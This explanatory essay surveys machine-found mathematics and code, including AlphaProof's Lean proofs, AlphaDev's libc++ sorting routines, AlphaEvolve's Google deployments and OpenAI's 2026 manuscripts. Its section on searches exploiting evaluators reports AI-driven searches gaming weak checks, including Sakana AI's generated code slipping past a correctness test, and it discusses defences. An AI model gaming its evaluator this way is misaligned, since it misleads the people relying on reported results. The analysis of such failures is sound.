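Gowers called it very impressive, and well beyond what he had thought possible, that the program could come up with "a non-obvious construction like this". Google DeepMind printed his remark without saying which construction he meant. His description fits the function in problem 6 well. Whichever construction he meant, he was surprised that a program had found the idea, and wasn't claiming that a person couldn't have.

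### Good ideas in ugly Lean

Readers reacted very differently to the Lean proofs. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the results to Lean's user community, whose members began reading the proofs that afternoon. Floris van Doorn congratulated the team and called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing".

His best example was problem 2. It asks for which positive whole numbers a and b the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. A short human argument uses the number ab + 1. For a = 2 and b = 3, this is 7. When n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, 7 divides both 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2. When n is 6, 12, 18 and so on, it divides neither, so the greatest common divisor never stops changing. The same argument rules out every pair except a = b = 1.

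AlphaProof's Lean proof starts with induction on the number 12, which it writes as (10)+2. Induction normally proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the smallest and then showing that each case implies the next. Here it served no purpose, because the statement didn't depend on the 12. AlphaProof completed the whole solution in the starting case, and in the remaining case it only had to prove something it could already assume.

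Van Doorn was amazed that a system taking "such stupid steps" still reached a solution. He thought a contestant who wrote the same proof would probably get full marks, since olympiad graders forgive irrelevant material if the right argument is also there. Full marks are therefore weak evidence of good style. Another participant, Kevin Lacker, was reminded of AlphaGo, which would play pointless moves once it was winning because they didn't change the result.

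Adam Topaz asked whether the training should reward shorter proofs. Hubert and colleagues later explained that it already did, but that the reward wasn't enough to remove a step like the induction. The search stops as soon as it finds a proof and doesn't go back to shorten it. The pointless induction also lowered the reward very little, because it added only one tactic and the reward counted only the longer branch, not the easy second case.

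Other complaints concerned the notation. Van Doorn found an expression that applied a function to −a with extra brackets and symbols that did nothing. Jireh Loreaux noticed syntax that he hadn't known was valid, though he was also impressed by how much AlphaProof could do in a single command. Kim Morrison took the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. That fits the training mix, since nine tenths of the examples during reinforcement learning came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and one tenth from mathlib.

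Lean experts added explanatory comments to the published proofs, and one of them said the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise". Readers who find the annotated versions easy to follow are therefore relying partly on those comments.

The evidence about style is thin. It covers a few solutions, and most of the remarks on the Lean text date from the day of the announcement. Van Doorn said he had read only the first few lines. These readers knew that a machine had written the proofs, and none did a blind comparison with human proofs. Their complaints about needless steps are specific enough to check, but their remarks about beauty or creativity are harder to separate from surprise that the system worked at all.

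### Olympiad proofs in English

A year later, language models wrote olympiad proofs directly in English. In July 2025, a version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said graders found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, according to three former medallists who marked its work for the company. Its proofs were clipped and read more like notes. Neither system solved problem 6, the tiling problem that researchers also gave to AlphaEvolve.

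The graders' praise for Deep Think can't be compared directly with van Doorn's criticism of AlphaProof. The problems were different, and a Lean proof, unlike one in English, has to be written so that a computer can check it. Much of what he disliked, such as the stray symbols, would disappear if the proof were translated into English. The induction on 12 would remain in a literal translation, but a person explaining the proof would leave it out.

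## Machine-found code in production software and chips

Code in a widely used product has to keep working as the software and hardware around it change, so its maintainers must be able to modify it, whereas nobody has to maintain an olympiad proof once graders accept it.

AlphaDev contributed sorting routines to a standard C++ library. AlphaEvolve contributed a rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, faster code for training and running language models, and a change to a circuit on one of Google's chips. Most of this code is short enough for an engineer to read, and some of it can affect speed but not correctness. Only the sorting routines are known to have had a public review, and nearly everything known about the other changes comes from Google.

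### AlphaDev's sorting routines in C++

The open-source compiler project LLVM maintains libc++, a C++ library that includes the standard sorting function many programs call. In January 2022 Marco Gelmi of DeepMind submitted *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (marcogelmi, 2022), which contained new routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. He mentioned in one sentence that reinforcement learning had generated them, and no reviewer asked how the search had worked. The reviewers accepted the routines in April 2022, 14 months before DeepMind announced AlphaDev.

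AlphaDev wrote instructions for x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make, but libc++ also has to run on ARM processors. Gelmi submitted C++ versions, which a compiler can translate for either kind. The next lines show the library's swap move with simpler names. The expression `test ? first : second` takes the first value if the test is true and the second otherwise.

```
p = C < A
T = p ? C : A
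C = p ? A : C
q = T < B
A = q ? A : B
B = q ? B : T
```

As in AlphaDev's own routine, B must be no larger than C at the start. When q is true, an ordinary version of the fifth line would put T into A, but the library's version leaves A alone because A already holds that value.

A compiler may turn each `?` into a conditional move or a branch. Gelmi confirmed in the review that the routines rely on conditional moves, but a reviewer, philnik, saw no way to force the compiler to produce them. The library therefore contains AlphaDev's shortcut but not its exact sequence of 17 instructions.

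The four-number routine in LLVM's source code consists of five ordinary comparators, without the shortcut, because AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the human sorting network.

### Where the speed came from

Google DeepMind (2023) reported that the new routines made the library up to 70% faster on short lists and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 numbers. The gain on long lists is small partly because the library rarely uses the new routines on them. According to Gelmi, for a piece of the list with 6 to 30 numbers, the library calls the three-number routine only once and sorts the rest with a different method.

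Most of the improvement came from avoiding branches, according to ldionne, the reviewer with the final say on the submission. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts working ahead, and a wrong prediction wastes that work. The old routines in libc++ were full of branches. Gelmi later confirmed that the new ones make extra comparisons in exchange for fewer branches.

The benchmarks for sorting four numbers show the same effect in reverse. Philnik noticed that many of the new routine's results were "generally pretty bad". Gelmi explained that these tests sorted the same order repeatedly, so the processor soon predicted the old routine's branches correctly. The new routine did very well on random orders.

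Programmers had known about branchless sorting networks for years, but nobody in the review compared AlphaDev's routines with an ordinary one, so the 70% figure doesn't measure the value of AlphaDev's discovery. Removing the instruction probably contributed little, since a handwritten 18-instruction routine was slightly faster in Ullrich and Hack's tests.

While the review was under way, nilayvaish (2022), in *Modify std::sort*, proposed changing how the same function splits long lists. The change used a known method, BlockQuickSort, which also avoids branches, and sorted numbers up to 50% faster. LLVM adopted this change too.

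### What the reviewers asked for

Philnik replied to the submission within half an hour. One of the first complaints was that `__magic_swap` was "a really bad name" for the function containing AlphaDev's shortcut. Gelmi renamed it to refer to partly sorted values, and the source code now has a comment warning that the second and third values must already be in order.

Much of the discussion was about when the library should use the new routines. Gelmi had proposed them for whole numbers and, at philnik's suggestion, extended them to numbers with fractional parts. Philnik then asked about values that are either a whole number or missing. On an ARM processor, the new routine took 14% longer than the old one to sort four of these, apparently because the compiler hadn't produced conditional moves.

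Another problem was that the new routine makes more comparisons on average. To sort three items, it always makes three, while the old routine makes two or three, averaging 2.67 if every order is equally likely. The extra comparisons take almost no time for plain numbers, but programmers can supply their own rule for comparing two items, and a slow rule could make the new routine slower overall.

Ldionne restated this argument to check his understanding and suggested using the new routines only with simple comparisons. Gelmi agreed, and the library now uses them only for plain numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted in ordinary ascending or descending order. After that restriction, ldionne called accepting the change a "no-brainer".

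The reviewers also found gaps in the library's tests. One noticed that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparison rule, which an existing test should have caught. That test sorted only memory addresses, so it never ran the new code for numbers. Gelmi extended the test to cover numbers and added lists of three, four and five items.

He also found that the main sorting tests checked only whether the output was in order, so a faulty routine that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 3 would have passed. Code that works by copying values is particularly prone to this error, so he added a check that the output contains the same items as the input.

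Other requests had little to do with sorting. The code had to compile under the 2003 version of C++, which caused several failures. Philnik also asked whether the new functions should belong to the library's binary interface, the set of functions that compiled programs can call. Removing functions from this interface can break those programs, so Gelmi marked the new ones as hidden.

One reviewer supported changing the algorithm but wanted to wait until the team had finished a newer version of the sorting function, which it would soon have to write.

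This review of a few dozen lines of code took ten weeks, although philnik had approved the sorting logic within the first ten days. Most of the remaining time was spent finding where the routines would slow programs down and making them easier for others to maintain.

### Changes after the merge

Other programmers have since modified the routines. The original three-number routine returned the number of swaps it had made, but Gelmi's did not, so the library had to keep both and use an extra layer of functions to choose between them. Klauser (2024) removed that layer in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* by making the branchless three-number routine return whether it had moved anything and letting the compiler choose a version by data type.

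Klauser could do this from the C++ code alone, without rerunning AlphaDev or consulting its neural network. A later version of LLVM's source still contains the same sequence of comparisons and swaps. The comments beside the routines describe the routines' assumptions but don't mention AlphaDev.

### A hash function in Abseil

Google DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to hashing, which turns a key, such as a customer's name, into a number that a program uses to find the record. In another announcement, Google DeepMind (2023) reported that the resulting routine was 30% more efficient for keys of 9 to 16 bytes, again by its own measurement. It contributed the routine to Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library.

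Hash functions are harder to check than sorting routines. A good one spreads keys evenly so that few land in the same place, but how evenly depends on which keys people use. Nobody can test every key, since there are 2⁷² possible keys of nine bytes alone. Later versions of Abseil's source code can use special processor instructions for hashing, and it is unclear whether AlphaDev's routine is still in use.

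### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Borg is the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no new job can use them. Avoiding this is a bin-packing problem in which each job has two sizes, one for processing and one for memory.

Novikov and colleagues published the rule that AlphaEvolve found. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine this score:

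score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg is more likely to place a job on a machine with a higher score, although other objectives also affect placement. The table shows a made-up job that needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory.

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 processors, 24 GB |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
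| 4 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.25 | −3.25 | 2 processors, 24 GB |
| 2 processors, 32 GB | 1 | 0.25 | −5.5 | 0 processors, 24 GB |

The last machine scores by far the worst because the job would strand 24 GB of memory. This penalty comes from the terms m/c and c/m, whose sum is smallest when c and m are equal, that is, when the job leaves the machine's free processors and memory in the same proportion as before. A job that needs a lot of memory therefore tends to go to a machine with a lot of memory to spare.

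The terms c and m favour machines with more free space, which is the opposite of best fit. The reason this helps is harder to see. Novikov and colleagues say the rule suits Google's workloads, but they didn't publish those workloads or the rule it replaced, so an outsider can't predict from the code that it would do better.

The code is still easy to inspect because it is so short. An engineer can see that it would try to divide by zero if a job needed no memory. An engineer can also spot and correct the misleading name "residuals" for c and m, which measure what the job takes rather than what is left over.

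AlphaEvolve started from the rule already in production. Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen. After Google introduced the new rule on all its machines, measurements matched the simulator's results. Google reports that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing resources. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues said the rule had been in production for over a year.

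Borg first lists the machines that can run a job, and the rule only ranks them. A bad rule could therefore have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it. This is why Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. The company reports that the formula performed better, though it gives no figures, and that engineers could more easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy it. When something goes wrong in a data centre, an engineer can calculate the formula's scores by hand and see why Borg, Google's job scheduler, picked one machine over another.

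### Faster code for training and running models

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a specialised chip. The kernel for multiplying large matrices divides them into tiles, because a whole matrix doesn't fit into the chip's fast memory. With 4,096×4,096 matrices and tiles of 128×128, the chip loads each entry of the first matrix 32 times. Tiles of 512×512 reduce this to eight loads but take up 16 times as much fast memory. The best size depends on the chip, the shapes of the matrices and what else the program is doing.

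Engineers can have a program try different tile sizes, but they have to repeat the search for every new input shape. They can also write a heuristic that chooses the size, but writing one requires detailed knowledge of the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved such a heuristic for a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models.

Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, had AlphaEvolve optimise running time on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's heuristic than with the one experts had written, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. If both figures are right, the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

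The heuristic only chooses how to divide up the work of a multiplication, so it can't change the result in exact arithmetic. Google has put it into production. Novikov and colleagues estimate in their technical report that AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering with a few days of automated experiments, but they put the engineering time at weeks in their announcement. The saving in labour is therefore less certain than the speed-up.

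AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention, the central calculation in most language models. This time it edited intermediate code that a compiler had already produced and optimised, which engineers normally read only when debugging. It made the FlashAttention kernel 32% faster for one model running on graphics chips, and the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster.

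These changes could have introduced errors, so the checks were stricter. During the search, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

Such code would be awkward to maintain, because recompiling the program would overwrite the edits. Novikov and colleagues suggest building the improvements into the compiler for particular uses. They don't say whether Google put the edited code into production.

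### A smaller circuit for Google's TPUs

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software called a synthesis tool turns the description into a network of components. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the part of Google's TPU chips that multiplies matrices. They wanted to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it calculates.

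AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. As an illustration, suppose a circuit multiplies two four-bit numbers. The largest result is 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in eight bits. If the designer provides a ninth bit, it is always 0, so removing it saves space without changing any result.

TPU designers checked that the new circuit was correct, and it had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods". They don't specify these methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the designers proved that the new circuit was equivalent to the original or tested the two on many inputs. Novikov and colleagues thank four people in the acknowledgements for verifying and validating the results.

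Google included the change in the design of an upcoming TPU, but it may not have made the chip any smaller. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the synthesis tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage. In practice, designers benefited by having it earlier and in Verilog, a language they could read. Novikov and colleagues argue that using Verilog makes engineers more likely to trust and adopt such suggestions.

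In the May 2026 account by Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, calls one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. If he means the 2025 circuit, his description is hard to reconcile with the fact that it was a simple rewrite that ordinary tools also found. If he means another circuit, Google doesn't explain in that account what it does or why it is counterintuitive. His remark is therefore weak evidence that AlphaEvolve designs circuits unlike those of human engineers.

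### Google's account in 2026

By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design TPUs and offering it to other companies through its cloud business. The table lists some results from the same account. All the figures come from Google or its partners.

| User | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Storing data in the Spanner database | 20% less write amplification |
| Google | Compiling software | Programs take up nearly 9% less storage |
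| Google | Deciding what to remove from a cache | Two days' work instead of months |
| PacBio | Correcting errors in DNA sequences | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Klarna | Training a large model | Twice as fast |
| FM Logistic | Planning routes | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Schrödinger | Training and running models of molecular forces | About four times as fast |

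Spanner's storage system keeps merging smaller files into larger ones, and AlphaEvolve improved the heuristics that control this merging. Each merge rewrites data that was already stored, which adds to write amplification, the amount of data a database writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to save. If saving 1 GB caused 10 GB of writing, a 20% reduction would cut that to 8 GB.

The compiler result may be the easiest for engineers to maintain. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for new optimisation strategies, which suggests people took ideas from its output instead of just installing the code.

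These results show that companies find AlphaEvolve useful, but they are little evidence of how strange its code is or how well it holds up. The account doesn't include the code, describe how engineers reviewed it, or mention any change they later had to withdraw. It lists only successes, so readers can't tell how often engineers rejected AlphaEvolve's output.

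## Trusting results that can be checked but not understood

People can rely on a machine-found result that they can't explain if they can check it well enough. Mathematicians multiplied out the 48-product scheme, which proved that it works for every pair of matrices. Google measured how much capacity its new scheduling rule recovered, but that figure depends on which jobs ran in its data centres.

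### What each kind of check guarantees

The table runs from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic identity | The result holds for all values | The arithmetic, and that the identity expresses the intended problem |
| Test of every case | The result holds in every case on the list | That the list is complete, and the program and hardware that ran the test |
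| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The proof checker, the axioms and the wording of the statement |
| Finite test suite | The program is right on those inputs | That other inputs behave like the ones in the sample |
| Measured score | The program did this well on this occasion | The measuring code, the machine and the sample |

A formal proof can cover far more kinds of claim than an identity can. It ranks lower in the table because people have more chances to make a mistake when they state a claim in a formal language.

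AlphaTensor's schemes pass the strongest check, but running that check on a computer also relies on the chip to calculate correctly. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced inconsistent results in his work on prime numbers to Intel's Pentium processor, which gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Repeating a calculation on a different kind of machine guards against such faults.

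A test suite can miss rare faults. A program that gives a wrong answer for one input in 1,000 will pass 80 randomly chosen tests about 92% of the time (0.999⁸⁰), and a tester would need about 3,000 such tests for a 95% chance of catching the fault. AlphaDev's decoding routine had 80 tests, though they were not random. Timings are even less certain, because they change with the chip, the compiler and the surrounding program.

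### The zero-one principle

Testing every case soon becomes impossible unless someone can prove that a few cases represent all the others. For sorting networks, the zero-one principle guarantees that a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any other list of the same length.

One faulty network for three numbers compares the second position with the third, then the first with the third, and stops. It turns 3, 2, 1 into 3, 1, 2 and then 2, 1, 3, with the 2 wrongly ahead of the 1. Replacing every number above 1 with a 1 and every other number with a 0 changes the input to 1, 1, 0. The network turns this into 1, 0, 1, which is also out of order. Making the same replacement in the faulty output 2, 1, 3 also gives 1, 0, 1.

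If a network leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller number s, then replacing every input number above s with 1 and the rest with 0 gives a list that the network also fails to sort. This works because a comparator puts the smaller value first, and the replacement can make two numbers equal but never reverses their order, so replacing the numbers before a comparator gives the same result as replacing them after it. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s therefore sorts every list of numbers.

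For 16 numbers, this leaves 65,536 lists to test instead of about 21 trillion orderings. But the shortcut depends on a proof about comparators, so Mankowitz and colleagues needed an extra condition before they could use it for AlphaDev's programs.

### What Lean leaves to people

A Lean proof may run to thousands of lines, but readers don't have to follow them. They rely on Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, and they can run a second, independently written kernel over the same proof. They can also have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, which shows whether it relies on `sorry`, a command that fills a gap without proving anything.

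No kernel can check that a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The claim that x − 5 = 0 has only one solution in natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, because 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all solutions. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

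### Searches that exploit the evaluator

A search for high scores will also find candidates that the evaluator scores highly by mistake. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". AlphaEvolve's programs exploited evaluators that tested conditions only at separate points, and evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.1)(x − 0.2) passes because it is zero at two of these points and positive at the rest, but at x = 0.15 it is −0.0025. Adding more test points makes such dips smaller but doesn't rule them out. If the function's slope can never be steeper than 1, one remedy is to require a value of at least 0.05 at every test point. Every point between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a test point, so the function cannot fall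 below zero.

The same thing can happen with measured speed. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search, had made common operations on Nvidia's graphics chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that some of the code was wrong, and one of them measured a slowdown where the company had reported a large gain. Sakana AI acknowledged that a memory-handling flaw in its evaluator had let some programs avoid the correctness check.

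Selection is enough to explain these cases, without the intention to deceive that "cheating" suggests. It also explains why a stronger search needs a better evaluator. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 gets a falsely high score. A programmer who tries 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one. A search that tries a million will find about 100, and an evolutionary search will then build on them. Real improvements to code that experts have already tuned are often a few per cent, so a false hundredfold gain will rank first.

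Some loopholes also take elaborate code to exploit, which random edits would hardly ever produce but a good language model might. One defence is a stricter check that the search never uses, because the search can't adapt to a test that doesn't affect its scores. The experts' review of AlphaEvolve's attention code was a check of this kind.

### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Long before these systems existed, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that it couldn't contain any of them.

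The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning that they can check it from beginning to end, but that nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof. Believing the theorem therefore requires evidence that a machine worked properly, which is the kind of evidence experimental scientists use. Tymoczko imagined Simon, a Martian mathematician so brilliant that people come to accept a theorem because "Simon says" it is true. He thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

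Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this doesn't make surveying part of what a proof is. In his view, a computer just gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations that readers accept because they trust whoever carried them out. The history of the four-color theorem gives these replies some support. The significant error that Ulrich Schmidt found in the early 1980s was in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand. Appel and Haken repaired it, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem. This reduces what people must trust to a small checker and a short statement, but the checker still runs on a computer, so Tymoczko's point holds in a weaker form.

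The Kepler conjecture says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that relied on about three gigabytes of programs and data. After several years, the head of a panel of 12 referees reported that the panel was 99% certain of the proof but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales then organised a formal proof, which a large team finished in 2014.

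Formal proofs answer doubts about correctness, but the mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with such doubts. People also wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians' real work was to advance human understanding. As a warning, he described his own work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He proved major theorems about them in the 1970s, but his papers did little to help others learn his way of thinking, and many mathematicians left the field even though plenty of interesting questions remained.

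An unexplained result can still be valuable under Thurston's argument. An engineer who wants to multiply matrices needs only a scheme that works. Once a result is verified, people also know that it is worth trying to explain, as the mathematicians who analyzed the 48-product scheme did. Thurston's warning applies when results arrive faster than anyone can explain them, or when nobody has a reason to try.

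### What an explanation adds

Map colouring shows how an explanation lets people generalise. On a doughnut-shaped surface, countries have at most six neighbours on average, so every map has a country with six or fewer. If we remove that country and colour the rest with seven colours, its neighbours use at most six of them, which leaves one free for the country when we put it back. Repeating this argument for smaller and smaller maps proves that seven colours are always enough.

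On a flat map, countries have fewer than six neighbours on average, so some country has at most five, and the same argument proves that six colours are enough. A reader can see exactly where the shape of the surface matters. Reducing six colours to four is much harder, and Appel and Haken needed a computer for the last step, from five to four. If a reader were told only that their program found no exceptions, they could not tell from that what to expect on a doughnut.

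An explanation also helps people predict where a result stops holding. Someone who understood FunSearch's Weibull heuristic for bin packing could have predicted that it would fail on other datasets without running the tests.

People who follow a proof can also notice when it proves the wrong statement. One warning sign is an unused assumption, which can mean that someone misstated the problem and made it much easier than intended. It can also mean that the theorem holds more generally, as when AlphaGeometry's proof never used the condition that a point was a midpoint.

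### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 mathematicians faced unexplained results on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs of many of them. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI told Dent that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

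Earlier releases that year had shown the limits of proofs with and without Lean. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to establish that they were correct without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after feedback from experts, at least five attempts looked correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

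noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten more results that the company published in August, each with a formal proof in Lean that anyone can recheck by machine. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean can't detect a missing citation or determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

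### Who has checked them

About 42% of the main results in the October release had Lean proofs, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that figure at the end of November. For the other results, readers depend on the written argument and on whoever has examined it.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, some of which needed repairs to their proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more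 errors to turn up.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he thinks some of the proofs that have no Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Those failures matter because readers can't judge how reliable the collection is from its successes alone. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If, for illustration, the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in 100, there would be 40 wrong proofs. If all 40 were among the 372 published problems, more than a tenth of the published solutions would be wrong.

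Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that the result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would immediately win a human author a Fields Medal. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at had better citations of other people's work.

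Some of the papers may be correct and still be of little use for now. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. The essay's author also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That reply isn't much evidence against the result, since a language model is the kind of unreliable grader that AlphaEvolve's programs exploited.

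### Rules for papers that nobody understands

A week before the release, a group of nine mathematicians and physicists called AGMAI published advice for AI companies. One member, Timothy Gowers, had helped mark AlphaProof's olympiad solutions. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, but it is independent and unpaid.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) starts from the norm that authors should understand their own arguments, verify them and take responsibility for them. If a mathematician fully understands a machine-written paper, the usual rules of preprints, peer review and talks apply. For papers that nobody yet understands, the group asks companies to do the following:

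- formalise the proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised;
- publish the prompts, the computing cost and a summary of the model's reasoning;
- explain how they chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve;
- deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls;
- help to pay for the work of understanding the results.

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It released Lean proofs, estimates of computing cost, statistics on attempted problems and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and it promised to fund workshops. But it put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and, according to International Business Times Australia, did not publish the prompts.

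The Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole approach and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Others wanted to change how the profession works. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard later in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice" and that experts in each subject should guide the formal libraries.

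### A formal proof of something else

One of the most prominent results of 2026 was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, published in September with a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the checked proof works may therefore be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

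In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. The committee published the Lean code first and the full manuscript about a month after the announcement.

Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a weaker kind of existence than the million-dollar prize problem requires, though he doesn't base this criticism on an error in the proof. For comparison, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains an infinite sublist that converges to some value, but knowing this isn't enough to find the value or its properties. The official description of the prize problem excludes such existence proofs unless the solver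 also establishes certain properties of the limit, and Woit says that OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them.

This is one critic's hostile reading, but the objection is specific enough that other specialists can test it against the formal statement and the prize rules without reading 1,147 pages. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit adds that the committee's assessments of the Yang–Mills material mainly confirm that the Lean code matches the claims made in words, and he calls the assessments of two related theories highly incomplete. Within hours of the code's release, other groups had begun using AI agents to write explanations of the proof from the code.

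## Whether language models make the solutions more humanlike

People find it easier to repair and extend a result that they can explain, so it would help to know which kinds of search produce such results. One hypothesis is that searches using language models do, because the models learn from code and mathematics that people wrote and so should propose humanlike candidates. Their discoveries should then be easier to read and explain than those of reinforcement learning from scratch, which doesn't learn from human work. Google DeepMind (2023) made a similar claim when it announced FunSearch and called its programs "concise and human-interpretable".

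But FunSearch differs from AlphaTensor in at least three ways. It uses a language model to generate candidates, searches for programs instead of coefficients, and favors short programs. Any of these could make its results easier to read.

### Two tables of coefficients

Matrix multiplication allows a fairly close comparison, because AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve both produced lists of coefficients for it. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from random cubes of numbers, while AlphaEvolve used language models trained on human text and code. Neither system's lists came with explanations of the entries. The most obvious difference between their 4×4 schemes is that AlphaEvolve's uses complex numbers, and this came from the program that people gave it to start from.

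Mathematicians have since found a short description of AlphaEvolve's scheme in terms of its symmetries. It is hard to credit the language model for this, because the model only rewrote a numerical optimiser, which then found the coefficients.

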